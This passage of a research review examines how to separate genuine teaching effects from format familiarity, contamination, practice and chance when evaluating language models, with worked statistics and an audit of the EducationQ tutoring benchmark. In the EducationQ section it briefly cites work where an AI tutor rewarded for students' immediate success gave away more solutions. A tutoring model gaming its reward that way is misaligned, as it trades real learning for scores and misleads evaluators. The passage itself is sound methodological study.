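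The result shows that the base model could acquire the same advantage with only one known answer, but not that the advantage consisted only of format familiarity (ΔF). A model that answers a question correctly in 41% of its attempts and learns to do so every time has become more consistent, which is different from learning to put its answer in a box. Whether this greater consistency counts as ability or familiarity depends on what the evaluator wants to know, but it should matter to someone who will ask the model each question once.

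Wang and Heckel also tested each stage separately on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Voting alone raised the score more than training on the single known answer, and the two together worked best. Voting probably teaches some format too, since answers the program can't read can't win the vote. But if the base model had only needed to learn the answer format, the single known answer should have supplied most of the gain.

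### Rewards by coin toss

Another way to estimate familiarity is to train the model with random rewards. The model answers mathematics problems as usual, but a coin toss determines whether each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0. This is a form of sham teaching, because the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

One might expect it to do nothing useful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of research on faulty rewards, give a formula for how much signal remains when a program sometimes rewards the wrong answers:

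J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that earn a reward and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that don't. Perfect rewards give J = 1. Rewards assigned by a fair coin give J = 0, and the theory predicts that the model will then drift in no particular direction. Training still works surprisingly well with reward errors as long as J stays above zero. In one reviewed study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% when all the rewards were correct, and learned nothing when half were reversed.

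Shao and colleagues found that random rewards could improve Qwen2.5-Math models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Random rewards clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, as did rewards for matching a popular wrong answer. The same training barely improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and sometimes lowered its accuracy. A version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions gained only slightly.

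Much of the improvement was familiarity with the prompt format. The official chat template for Qwen models adds markers around the user's message, but the base model had never trained on conversations in that form. Wu and colleagues found that the template greatly lowered the base model's score, and that without it the base model did about as well as the trained model. An evaluator who used the template in the first test could therefore have obtained most of the gain by removing it.

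Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. One explanation, from Shao and colleagues, is clipping, a rule in GRPO that discourages training from moving a token's probability too far in one update. A common setting puts the limits at 80% and 120% of the old probability. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping restrains movement in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping restrains only decreases. As a result, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely.

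A second explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that random rewards do less damage to a model that is already usually right before this training, because it writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded. The third is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's original training data.

### Had the Qwen models already seen the problems?

Wu and colleagues looked for contamination by giving models the beginning of each test problem and letting them continue. A model that has never seen a problem should rarely complete it word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly when given the first 60%.

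| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given only part of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On the newer LiveMathBench, the Qwen model's rate fell to 2.0%. General skill in mathematics can't explain this contrast, because a solver can't work out the answer to an incomplete question. Some endings are easy to guess, and with 80% of the text even Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH-500 problems, so the results with shorter openings are more convincing.

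The next step was to repeat the training on problems that could not have leaked. Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Many of the answers are long decimals, which a model rarely gets exactly right, so the researchers gave partial credit for an answer a when the correct value was b:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

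If the correct value is 200 and the model answers 199.6, it receives a reward of about 0.80. With these rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on expressions with five and ten steps. Its average eventually exceeded the average it would have had before training if only the best of sixteen attempts at each problem counted. Random rewards produced small, unstable improvements on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. When Wu and colleagues rewarded wrong answers and withheld rewards from right ones, performance collapsed.

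They concluded that random rewards lead the model to retrieve memorised answers, and attributed this to the combination of clipping and contamination. A memorised answer consists of tokens that are already very likely, and clipping makes likely tokens even more likely. Answers to new arithmetic problems contain more tokens with middling probabilities, which clipping boosts less.

The evidence of contamination is strong, but the training experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Besides being new, the problems differ from those in MATH-500 because they are long calculations with awkward decimals and hardly any words. Random rewards may have failed because this kind of problem was unfamiliar, rather than because these particular problems were new.

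Contamination also affects how to interpret the 27-point gap. Wang and Heckel tested Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, and some of the base model's recovery may have come from memorised answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of it, because the gap also shrank for the Llama models, and Wu and colleagues found few signs that a larger Llama model had memorised MATH-500.

### Random rewards on new problems

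In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards could also help on newly generated problems. They used OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers published copies saved throughout its original training. The first of the two training stages used a broad collection of mostly web text, and the second added selected material, including school mathematics problems.

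The researchers generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems, trained each saved copy on 800 of them, and tested it on the other 200. After training with random rewards, 15 of the 96 runs that started from second-stage copies reached 50% accuracy, compared with none of the 200 runs that started from first-stage copies. The numbers in the problems were random, so the models are unlikely to have remembered specific answers. However, random rewards began to work only after the original training had included similar problems, as we would expect if they mainly help a model use a skill it has already practised.

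Large gains were also unreliable. The earliest second-stage copy started at 13.5%. Four of its eight runs finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The average final score was 40.3%, a gain of almost 27 points and the largest average gain among the twelve second-stage copies. Only three of the twelve gained more than ten points on average, and the worst lost 11.8.

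### A mathematics lesson made of random tokens

The problems themselves may contain information about correct answers, even if random rewards do not. Mao and colleagues trained the last copy of OLMo-2 from the second stage with random rewards, but replaced the training problems with other text. They always tested the model on real problems. In all but one condition, the prompt still included an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a final number. The model scored 20.5% before training.

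| Text in the training prompts | Runs | Best score | Average score | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 32 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 3 | 15 |
| Problems with their words shuffled | 16 | 55.5 | 15.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated questions | 16 | 86.5 | 23.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5 | 17.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens alone | 32 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |

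Training on random tokens with an instruction to do mathematics lowered the average score by three points, although the best scores suggest that a model can teach itself arithmetic this way. Training on the original problems lowered the average by more than six points, and nearly half of those runs ended close to zero.

Choosing the best of 32 runs inflates the score through chance, just as choosing the best of many prompts does. The choice also requires the answer key, even though the training never used it.

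With the instruction, 16 of the 32 runs on random tokens gained or lost more than ten points, compared with none without it. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in large gains alone, four runs against none, could easily be. Mao and colleagues also removed digits and words such as "solve" from the random tokens when they omitted the instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the instruction's effect.

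A likely reason is that random rewards make the weights drift within a single run, even though they push the model in no particular direction on average. The model's answers determine which behaviour the drift affects. When asked to solve a problem, the model writes something like a solution, so the drift can strengthen or ruin its way of solving problems, whereas after gibberish the drift mostly affects other behaviour. Mao and colleagues cite a related result by Clay and colleagues, who found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it trained on mathematics prompts but did little for its score on a standard mathematics test when it trained on general conversations.

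Results for other models were mixed. With random tokens and the instruction, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 44.3% to an average of 50.8% over eight runs. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 25.5% to an average of 16.6%, although one of its runs reached 64.0%.

Random rewards can also undo earlier learning. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues gave OLMo-2 correct rewards for 50 steps and random ones for the next 450. Two of the five runs had reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but ended at 1.0% and 3.0%. Random-reward training is therefore a poor substitute for no training, since part of a taught model's lead over a randomly rewarded one could come from damage done by the random rewards.

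### Testing the rival explanations

The OLMo-2 experiments suggest that none of the three explanations is complete. Contamination can't explain gains on newly generated problems, unless the term also covers having seen similar problems. Clipping isn't necessary for large gains. In an early set of 55 runs, some runs with random rewards gained more than 30 points even though the training program recorded no token outside the clipping limits. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use clipping, showed a similar pattern. Complete solutions helped from fairly early in the original training, whereas solutions with every number masked helped mainly in the second stage. The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is rough because the two kinds of training were not closely matched.

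To test the explanation based on starting accuracy, Mao and colleagues took the last copy from the first stage and the earliest from the second. They saved the answers that each copy wrote, attached random rewards, and trained both copies on the same material, so rewarding wrong answers should do equal damage to both. With answers from the first-stage copy, that copy gained 0.6 points on average over 16 runs, and the second-stage copy gained 4.5. With answers from the second-stage copy, the first-stage copy gained 2.9 points and the second-stage copy gained 13.7. The quality of the answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something about the model that learns from them must matter too.

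The statistical evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because only one of the six planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In that comparison, the second-stage copy changed more when both copies learned from first-stage answers, but this included changes in either direction, so the result does not show that the second-stage copy improved more reliably.

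### Equal scores and unequal potential

Vygotsky imagined two children with the same test score who would benefit very differently from help. Mao and colleagues found something similar in two early checkpoints of OLMo-2, which both solved 3.5% of the arithmetic problems before training. After 500 steps of training with correct rewards, the earlier checkpoint solved about 5% on average over four runs, and the later one about 31%. Their best runs reached 8.5% and 55.0%, respectively.

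They use the term reachability for what a model can attain with further training:

Reach(θ₀, B) = the highest value of E[J(A(θ₀, B))] over all allowed procedures A

Here θ₀ is the starting model, B is the training budget and J is the score on the task. A is a training procedure, and E is the average over the random course of training. The reachable gain is this value minus the starting score J(θ₀). (Strictly, it is the upper limit of these averages, which no single procedure may quite attain.)

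The answer depends on which procedures the evaluator allows. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do without being told the answers has to exclude procedures that use the answer key, including any that use it to choose the best run or decide when to stop. Random-reward training doesn't use the key, so its average gain is a lower limit on the reachable gain. This limit is sometimes useless. For random tokens with the instruction, it is minus three points, while the gain with no further training would be zero. The best score of 68.5% is little evidence of what is reachable, because the reachable gain is defined using the average over runs.

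Reachability is similar to the zone that Cui and Sachan measured, but it uses training where they used examples. Both measure how much a model improves under certain conditions, not why it improves. A model may have a large reachable gain because it is ready to learn arithmetic, or because it already knows arithmetic and only needs to learn how to finish an answer.

The scoring of the OLMo-2 experiments shows how hard these cases are to tell apart. Some of the saved copies solved a problem correctly, then wrote a new problem. The scoring program could read the answer from the new problem and mark the copy wrong. When Mao and colleagues cut off each answer where the new problem began, the last copy saved in the first stage started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%. Further training with correct rewards had raised this copy to an average of 82.0% under the original scoring, so about half of the nearly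 80-point gain may have come from learning to stop. The original scoring may also have hidden a difference in how many problems the two copies that scored 3.5% could solve.

The same correction raised the starting score of the earliest second-stage copy only from 13.5% to 14.5%, so learning to stop can't explain most of its large gains with random rewards. This copy and the other successful ones also hadn't learned the answer format in the prompt, which asked for the final number on a separate line after a special marker. When the researchers accepted only answers in that form, all 15 runs that had finished above 50% fell below 50%, and 11 of them scored zero.

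The correction also changes the result of the experiment in which both copies trained on the same answers. Under the original scoring, random rewards barely affected the first-stage copy. The corrected scoring, which ignores the invented problems, shows that its average accuracy fell from 41.5% to 28.8% when it trained on its own answers and to 21.2% when it trained on the second-stage copy's.

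## Which control conditions separate teaching from practice?

Random rewards sometimes ruined a model, and a well-trained copy would look excellent next to it. The size of a teaching effect always depends on what the evaluator compares it with, even when the teaching is a lesson in the prompt. If two conditions of an experiment, called arms, differ in only one ingredient, the difference between their scores estimates what that ingredient contributed.

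### Six arms

For the right-to-left puzzles, six arms cover most of the explanations raised so far. In each arm, the model takes the same retest with the same sampling settings and scoring program.

| Arm | What the context holds besides the retest | What a difference in score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh rerun | Nothing | Against the first test: chance, or an unnoticed change to the model |
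| Retained transcript | The first test and the model's unmarked answers | Against the fresh rerun: practice, whether it helps or harms |
| Format instructions only | How to write the answer | Against the fresh rerun: knowing the answer format |
| Irrelevant lesson | An accurate lesson of equal length on another subject | Against the format instructions: having a long, lesson-like prompt |
| Sham teaching | A lesson that looks like the real one but gives away neither the rule nor any answers | Against the irrelevant lesson: cues from the topic and the type of puzzle |
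| Full teaching | The real lesson | Against the sham: the lesson's correct content |

The irrelevant lesson could explain how to round numbers to the nearest ten, with six worked examples that each end in a bare number. The examples would show the model the format for answers, but the lesson would contain nothing about the @ sign or working from right to left. It has to be as long as the real lesson because a long prompt can lower a score by itself, as the grammar book did for translation into Guarani.

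Sham teaching is harder to write. The evaluator could keep the six worked puzzles from the real lesson, swap their answers at random and replace the explanation with a paragraph on the history of notation. A lesson that taught a wrong rule, such as working from left to right, would be a poor sham because it could push the score below that of a model with no lesson. Swapped answers can also lower the score if the model guesses instead of calculating. The evaluator should therefore report the sham score next to the score from the fresh rerun. If the sham score is lower, part of the gap between sham and real teaching is harm done by the sham.

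An evaluator who starts every retest in a new episode can drop the retained-transcript control. The fresh rerun is still worth keeping because it takes little effort, can expose an unnoticed update, and shows how much the score varies by chance.

### Random labels as a control for probes

Researchers who study the inside of language models have a similar problem with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the numbers a model computes when it processes the word. A probe may succeed because those numbers encode the property or because it learned the property from its own training examples.

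John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a remedy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In their control task, every word receives a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Grammar can't predict these labels, so a probe can only do well by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

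Suppose two probes both identify parts of speech with 97% accuracy, but one gets 70% of the random labels right and the other 92%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two accuracies, are 27 and 5 points. Hewitt and Liang found that flexible probes tended to resemble the second, so their high accuracy was weaker evidence about the model.

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from memorising, because a probe that can memorise random labels may not have done so on the real task. The control task shows only what the probe can do on its own. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on a skill could run a similar control by fine-tuning a second copy, for the same number of steps, on answers that follow an arbitrary code. If the second copy also reaches a high score, the training is enough to teach a task from scratch.

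### Identical copies in place of matched groups

Psychologists can't both teach and not teach the same child, so they compare groups and hope that the groups started out equal, which small groups often don't. In *The Dual Impact of Pretest Sensitisation*, a study of a science education programme, the group due to be taught averaged 9.61 on the pretest and the control group averaged 7.86, so the taught group would have finished ahead even if the programme had had no effect.

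No arm has such a head start when the arms are copies of a model with fixed weights, because each begins with the same weights and an empty context. The evaluator can also give every puzzle to every arm and compare the results on each puzzle with and without the lesson.

Arms can still differ for reasons other than teaching. A silent model update could fall between the control episodes and the taught ones, but alternating between arms request by request prevents its effect from looking like teaching. The wording of a lesson can also affect the result. A single irrelevant lesson may happen to suit the model badly, so it is safer to write several versions of each lesson and check whether the result holds across them. Another model may also respond differently, since all the arms use copies of the same one.

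Copies in a training experiment start with the same weights, but each training run proceeds differently. The evaluator therefore needs several runs in every arm, for reasons given below under uncertainty.

### A filler activity as the control

Sternberg and colleagues controlled for practice in a study of dynamic assessment with 1,500 fourth-grade pupils in 24 schools. After a unit of mathematics, pupils took two tests, half an hour apart. Between the tests, some classes had a problem-solving lesson in which the teacher demonstrated two items from the first test. The other classes did unrelated filler tasks (writing a creative story and making a collage). Both groups had the same practice and were presumably about equally tired, so a difference between them on the second test should reflect the lesson.

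In geometry, pupils who had the lesson did significantly better than those who had the filler (p = 0.003). The difference in equivalent fractions was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.291). The comparison was incomplete for the measurement unit because no pupils from the dynamic teaching programme had taken the filler version. According to the study's summary, the lesson "tends to lead to higher student achievement", which fits the geometry result but overstates the results as a whole.

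The study also has control groups with misleading names. The summary refers to an irrelevant-treatment group and a no-treatment group, but according to the method section, pupils in these groups had either a mathematics course based on Sternberg's theory of intelligence or their school's usual mathematics lessons. Because both groups were taught mathematics, comparing the dynamic programme with them shows whether it was better than other mathematics teaching. Only the comparison with the filler activity isolates what the half-hour lesson added to practice.

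Whole schools were assigned to the conditions, so differences between schools could be mistaken for effects of teaching. The researchers adjusted for pretest scores and for differences between teachers, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of tutoring by language models, describes a system in which two programs acted out a script that teachers could edit. Students found it more engaging than reading, but it gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning. The system might well have looked effective if the control group had done nothing, which is a less demanding comparison than reading.

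### When the first test changes what teaching does

A first test may make people more receptive to the teaching, an effect that neither a filler activity nor an untaught group reveals. For example, a pupil who has just failed a question on fractions may listen more carefully when the teacher explains fractions. Researchers call this pretest sensitisation, and McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, warn that it can bias even a randomised trial.

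In 1949, Richard Solomon designed an experiment to detect whether taking a first test affects results on a later one. It randomly divides participants into four groups, and only two of them take the first test.

| Group | First test | Teaching | Final test | Hypothetical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT | Yes | Yes | Yes | 66 |
| P | Yes | No | Yes | 43 |
| T | No | Yes | Yes | 55 |
| 0 | No | No | Yes | 40 |

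The two untaught groups differ only in whether they took the first test. As *Promoting coping competence for psychological stressors in nursing training* explains, comparing them gives an estimate of pure practice and memory effects, which is 3 points here. Teaching alone adds 15 points, from 40 to 55. Sensitisation is the interaction, meaning the amount by which the effect of teaching differs between those who took the first test and those who didn't:

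I = (Y_PT − Y_P) − (Y_T − Y_0)

Y is a group's average final score. In the example, I = (66 − 43) − (55 − 40) = 8. An ordinary trial with only the two pretested groups would show a teaching effect of 23 points, but teaching would add only 15 points for people who hadn't taken a first test.

Researchers usually estimate the interaction by regression, as in *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*:

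Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃TP + error

T is 1 for people who received the teaching, P is 1 for people who took the first test, and each is 0 otherwise. β₃ is the coefficient for the interaction between T and P. MRC CBU's *Solomon's four group design*, a guide from a research unit in Cambridge, recommends a procedure by Braver and Braver that starts by testing for this interaction. If there is no sign of it, the researcher can combine all four groups to estimate the effect of teaching more precisely.

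An interaction is hard to detect. With groups of equal size, its standard error is twice that of the combined teaching effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many participants. Finding no significant interaction in a small study therefore does not rule out a sizeable one.

A model retested in a new episode retains nothing from the first test. The four groups then reduce to two, because PT and T have the same expected score, as do P and 0, and the interaction is zero. All four groups are useful if the evaluator keeps the transcript in context or if training on the first test changes the weights. They are also useful when a tutor adapts the lesson to the model's first answers, because the teaching then depends on the first test.

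### Dividing a gain of 35 points

Suppose the evaluator now has two equally difficult forms of the puzzle test. (The next section covers how to check that they are equally difficult.) The model scored 40% on the original form. With a lesson and the corrected first test in its context, it scores 75% on the same form, a gain of 35 points. The evaluator then runs three more arms on the new form.

| Form | In the context | Score | Difference from the row above |
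|---|---|---|---|
| New | Bare prompt only | 40% | |
| New | Irrelevant lesson | 54% | 14 |
| New | Real lesson | 63% | 9 |
| Original | Real lesson and corrected first test | 75% | 12 |

The irrelevant lesson contains nothing about the rule, so she attributes its 14 points to format familiarity. The nine-point difference between the two lessons is the effect of the teaching. The last 12 points appear only when the corrected answers to the puzzles are in the model's context, so they count as item exposure. On this reading, about a quarter of the original gain came from learning the rule.

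This division assumes, among other things, that the forms are equally hard. If the original form were three points easier, three of the 12 points would reflect easier puzzles and nine would reflect exposure.

She also assumes that the irrelevant lesson shows the answer format as clearly as the real lesson does. If the real lesson shows it more clearly, some of the nine points should be counted with the 14. A sham lesson in the made-up notation would help because it could show the same kind of puzzle and the same answer format.

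The corrected test may also do more than give the model answers to copy, because its corrections are further examples of the rule and might help with any puzzle. The evaluator can check this by adding the corrected test to the context when the model takes the new form. If the score rises from 63% to 67%, four of the 12 points come from general learning and only eight from having seen these particular items.

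The effect of the lesson's content can depend on whether the model can already use the answer format, so the order in which the researcher adds the two matters. The nine points measure how much the content helps a model that can already use the format. To measure how much it helps a model that can't, she would have to teach the rule without showing the format, which is difficult but possible.

### Retesting only the failures

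An evaluator may want to save money by teaching and retesting only the questions the model got wrong. Suppose there are 200 questions, and the model has a 40% chance of solving each one on any attempt. It will fail about 120 on the first test. If the evaluator reruns those 120 without any teaching, the model will solve about 48. Its score on this set rises from 0 to 40%, and if she also counts the 80 questions it solved the first time as correct, its overall score appears to rise from 40% to 64%.

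She misses the losses because she didn't rerun the 80 questions that the model solved at first. On a rerun, the model would have failed about 48 of them. These losses cancel out the gains, so the expected score on all 200 questions is 40% both times. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people or questions are selected for an extreme result, the luck that contributed to it is unlikely to repeat.

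An evaluator can't calculate the size of this false gain from the average score. Suppose instead that the model can never solve half of the questions and has an 80% chance on each of the others. It still averages 40% and fails about 120. But only about 20 of those failures are questions it can sometimes solve, and it will pass about 16 of them on a rerun, a third as many as in the first example. The evaluator therefore has to measure the effect by rerunning the same failed questions afresh, without teaching, and comparing the taught score with the result. A simpler solution is to retest every question.

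If the program always picks the most probable token, an exact rerun should reproduce every error and the false gain should disappear. But almost any change to the prompt, including an irrelevant lesson, can change borderline answers in either direction. A retest of failures detects only the changes from wrong to right, so the false gain can return.

### The same number of attempts in every arm

A model that gets more attempts will solve more problems, even without feedback. This matters most in research on programming, where a common procedure called self-repair gives the model its failed program and the test results and asks for a correction. Researchers often compared self-repair with a single attempt, and so attributed the benefit of the extra attempts to the feedback.

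Theo Olausson and colleagues made the fairer comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) by dividing the success rate of self-repair by that of independent attempts from the same model with the same budget. A value above 1 meant that repair was the better use of the budget. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on APPS, a set of programming problems, repair was not always better than independent attempts and was often worse when the budget was small. It did better when the model started from several different programs. The researchers found it hard to predict when repair would work.

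In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) separated the feedback into parts. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder attempted 378 short programming tasks and could retry each failed task up to eight times. In one arm, the model received only the original task again. In another, it saw its failed program and a placebo notice stating only that the program was wrong. A third arm added the test output, and a fourth also asked the model to explain the failure before rewriting. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

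| Weights | One attempt | Task again | Failed program and notice | With test output | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

With feedback, the smallest model scored 12.2 points higher than it did with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than it did by simply trying again. The test output gave no measurable improvement over the placebo at any model size. The likely reason is that seeing a failed program led the models to repeat it. When they could see the old program, 33 to 68% of their retries were almost identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh.

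Verma also ran a control close to an irrelevant lesson, showing the models two correct solutions to other tasks before they began. Their scores hardly changed, so the drop in scores under the placebo came from the model's own failed attempt rather than from extra code in the prompt. The drop was largest in weak models, whose first attempts were presumably worst. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters lost 13.8 points under the placebo, while the largest Qwen model lost about two.

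That trend may explain why *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about self-repair. It compared four models on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, and self-repair matched or beat independent attempts for all but the weakest, which had 8 billion weights. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* also found that repair used 11 to 54% fewer tokens than independent attempts, whereas for Verma's smallest model it used about twice as many. Some of this difference may depend on when the attempts stop. Verma's models stopped as soon as a program passed the tests, so a condition that succeeded more often also used fewer tokens.

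Arms with equal numbers of attempts can therefore use different numbers of tokens, so an evaluator should report both. She should also check the limit on answer length. Verma found during preparation that one such limit was cutting off answers in one arm but not in another, which caused part of the difference in scores. The same checks showed that a model that always chose the most probable token would return an identical program on every retry, which would have made retrying look worthless.

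When the lesson is in the prompt, the budget includes everything the model writes before its answer. If the taught model reasons for a thousand tokens and the control model for fifty, some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Asking the control model to reason at the same length is one way to check.

### Uncertainty across items and runs

Because every arm answers the same questions, the evaluator can compare results question by question. Suppose the new form in the worked example has 400 puzzles. The model solves 216 after the irrelevant lesson and 252 after the real one. Between the two arms, 76 puzzles change from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong, and the other 284 stay the same. If b and c are the two kinds of change and n is the number of puzzles, the difference and its standard error are

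D = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The difference is 9 points with a standard error of about 2.7, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 14 points. If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from different puzzles, the standard error would be about 3.5 and the interval would run from 2 to 16. Pairing the scores by puzzle makes the estimate more precise because it removes the variation caused by some puzzles being harder than others.

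McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the lesson made no difference, each of the 116 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as uneven as 76 to 40 would occur about once in a thousand experiments. Verma used this test and estimated confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original tasks and recalculates the difference. An evaluator who compares many arms without a correction will eventually find a "significant" difference by luck. For several comparisons at once, Verma applied Holm's correction. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails.

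The puzzles and the runs are separate sources of uncertainty. Another set of puzzles might benefit more or less from the lesson, and another run on the same puzzles would give slightly different answers. If the model answers each of n puzzles r times in both arms, the variance of the average gain is approximately

Var(gain) = (σ²_items + σ²_runs / r) / n

Here σ²_items is how much the true gain varies between puzzles, and σ²_runs is the variance from sampling the answers. More runs can't make up for a small set of puzzles. With plausible values of 0.09 and 0.47, the standard error for 20 puzzles run once each is about 17 points, and running each puzzle 25 times reduces it to about 7. Running 200 puzzles once each reduces it to about 5, with fewer than half as many answers as the 25 runs require.

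With further training, the sample size that matters is the number of training runs, because all the answers from one run come from the same weights. The OLMo-2 experiments showed that runs from the same copy can produce very different results. An evaluator who trained a copy once and tested it on ten thousand problems would measure that run's outcome very precisely but would not learn how much outcomes vary between runs.

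### An audit of EducationQ

Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, used a test-teach-retest design to measure how well 14 language models teach. In the main experiment, the student model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions (198 from the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond and 1,300 from MMLU-Pro) and got 47.73% right. A tutor then discussed each question with it for five rounds, and the student answered the question again. The gain ranged from 1.20 points, with the small model Phi-3.5-mini as the tutor, to 11.01 points, with a second copy of Llama 3.1 70B.

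The retest used only questions from the first test, and for each one the student's context included its original reasoning and the whole conversation about that question. The gain therefore measures how much a conversation helped the student correct a particular answer. It does not measure whether the student could then answer a new question on the same subject.

The best tutor was the same model as the student, so it can't have known more about law or chemistry. The tutors could not see the answer options but, unlike the student, they were told whether the student's first answer was right. A student that learned only which of its answers were wrong, and then guessed at random among the remaining options (three on GPQA Diamond and nine on MMLU-Pro), would correct about 110 questions, a gain of 7.4 points. Twelve of the 14 tutors produced smaller gains.

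The calculation does not show that the tutors merely passed on the mark. They were told not to reveal the answer, and when the small model Mistral Nemo tutored a copy of itself on GPQA Diamond, the score didn't change, although the tutor had the same information. Three tutors also ranked in the same order with three different students, so the tutors do differ. It is unclear whether the better tutors teach better or make better use of the mark.

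One of the published conversations shows how the mark can influence the student's answer. A salesman earns a commission of 6.5% and receives $275.08, and the question asks for his sales. The correct answer, $4,232, isn't among the options, so the student chose the closest one, $4,230. The answer key wrongly gives $4,243. In the second round, the tutor told the student that its answer "was marked as incorrect" and asked it to consider rounding errors. The student mentioned $4,243 as another possibility, and the tutor later offered an example with sales of $4,242.50. The student wrongly agreed that this would produce the same commission, switched to $4,243 and received credit on the retest. It had replaced a nearly correct answer with a worse one, though Shi and colleagues present the conversation as an example of sophisticated teaching.

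In another published conversation, about how to secure a jury trial, the tutor asked whether it was wise to wait before demanding one. The student then chose the correct option, to include the demand in the complaint. The tutor praised this choice and two rounds later asked whether "including the demand in the complaint" was sufficient. The student had found the answer before the tutor repeated it, but the praise and repetition left little doubt that it was right.

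Human experts reviewed 50 pairs of conversations and reported no case of a tutor directly revealing an answer. The questionnaire covered only direct disclosure, so it would not have detected hints that an answer was wrong. Adak and colleagues cite other work in which rewarding a tutor for its students' immediate success made it give away more solutions.

The number of questions is large enough to support the main result. With Llama 3.1 70B as tutor, 200 answers changed from wrong to right and 36 from right to wrong, a net gain of 164, though the reported 11.01 points correspond to 165. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 13 points. For Phi-3.5-mini, the reported ratio of losses to gains implies that about 58 answers improved and 40 got worse, a difference that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment for three tutors on 448 questions and found almost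 identical gains. However, this only checks variation between runs, which was limited because the program always chose the most probable token. It doesn't show how much the gains would vary with other questions.

The counts also help explain why Llama did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the second-best tutor. Llama corrected only 12 more answers, but it spoiled 39 fewer. A tutor that is told which answers are right can avoid casting doubt on them, so the mark may have contributed to this part of Llama's lead as well.

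The study has no arm in which the student takes the retest without a tutor. The simplest such control would give the student its first reasoning and ask it to answer again. A closer match would add five neutral requests to think further, with replies of the usual length, so that the student did as much reasoning as in the tutored arms. To isolate the effect of the mark, the researchers could withhold it from the tutor or, as a form of sham teaching, replace it with a coin toss. If Llama still raised the score by 11 points without the real marks, its questions would explain the gain.

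## How are parallel test forms built and checked for language models?

A retest on new questions would have shown whether the student model in EducationQ had learned something it could use on other questions, but only if the new questions were about as hard as the old ones. Its score would rise even after a useless lesson if the new questions were easier, and might not rise after a good lesson if they were harder.

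### What makes two forms parallel

In the strictest sense, two forms are parallel if every test-taker has the same expected score on both, whatever their ability:

E[S_A | θ] = E[S_B | θ] for every θ

Equal scores from a single language model don't show that two forms are parallel. Suppose a model solves half of each form before a lesson. It has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle on form A, while on form B it has a 95% chance on half the puzzles and a 5% chance on the rest. Under the Rasch model, a lesson that raises the language model's ability by one unit raises its score to 73% on form A but only 55% on form B. An evaluator who tested with form A and retested with form B would report a gain of 5 points, instead of the 23 that form A would have shown.

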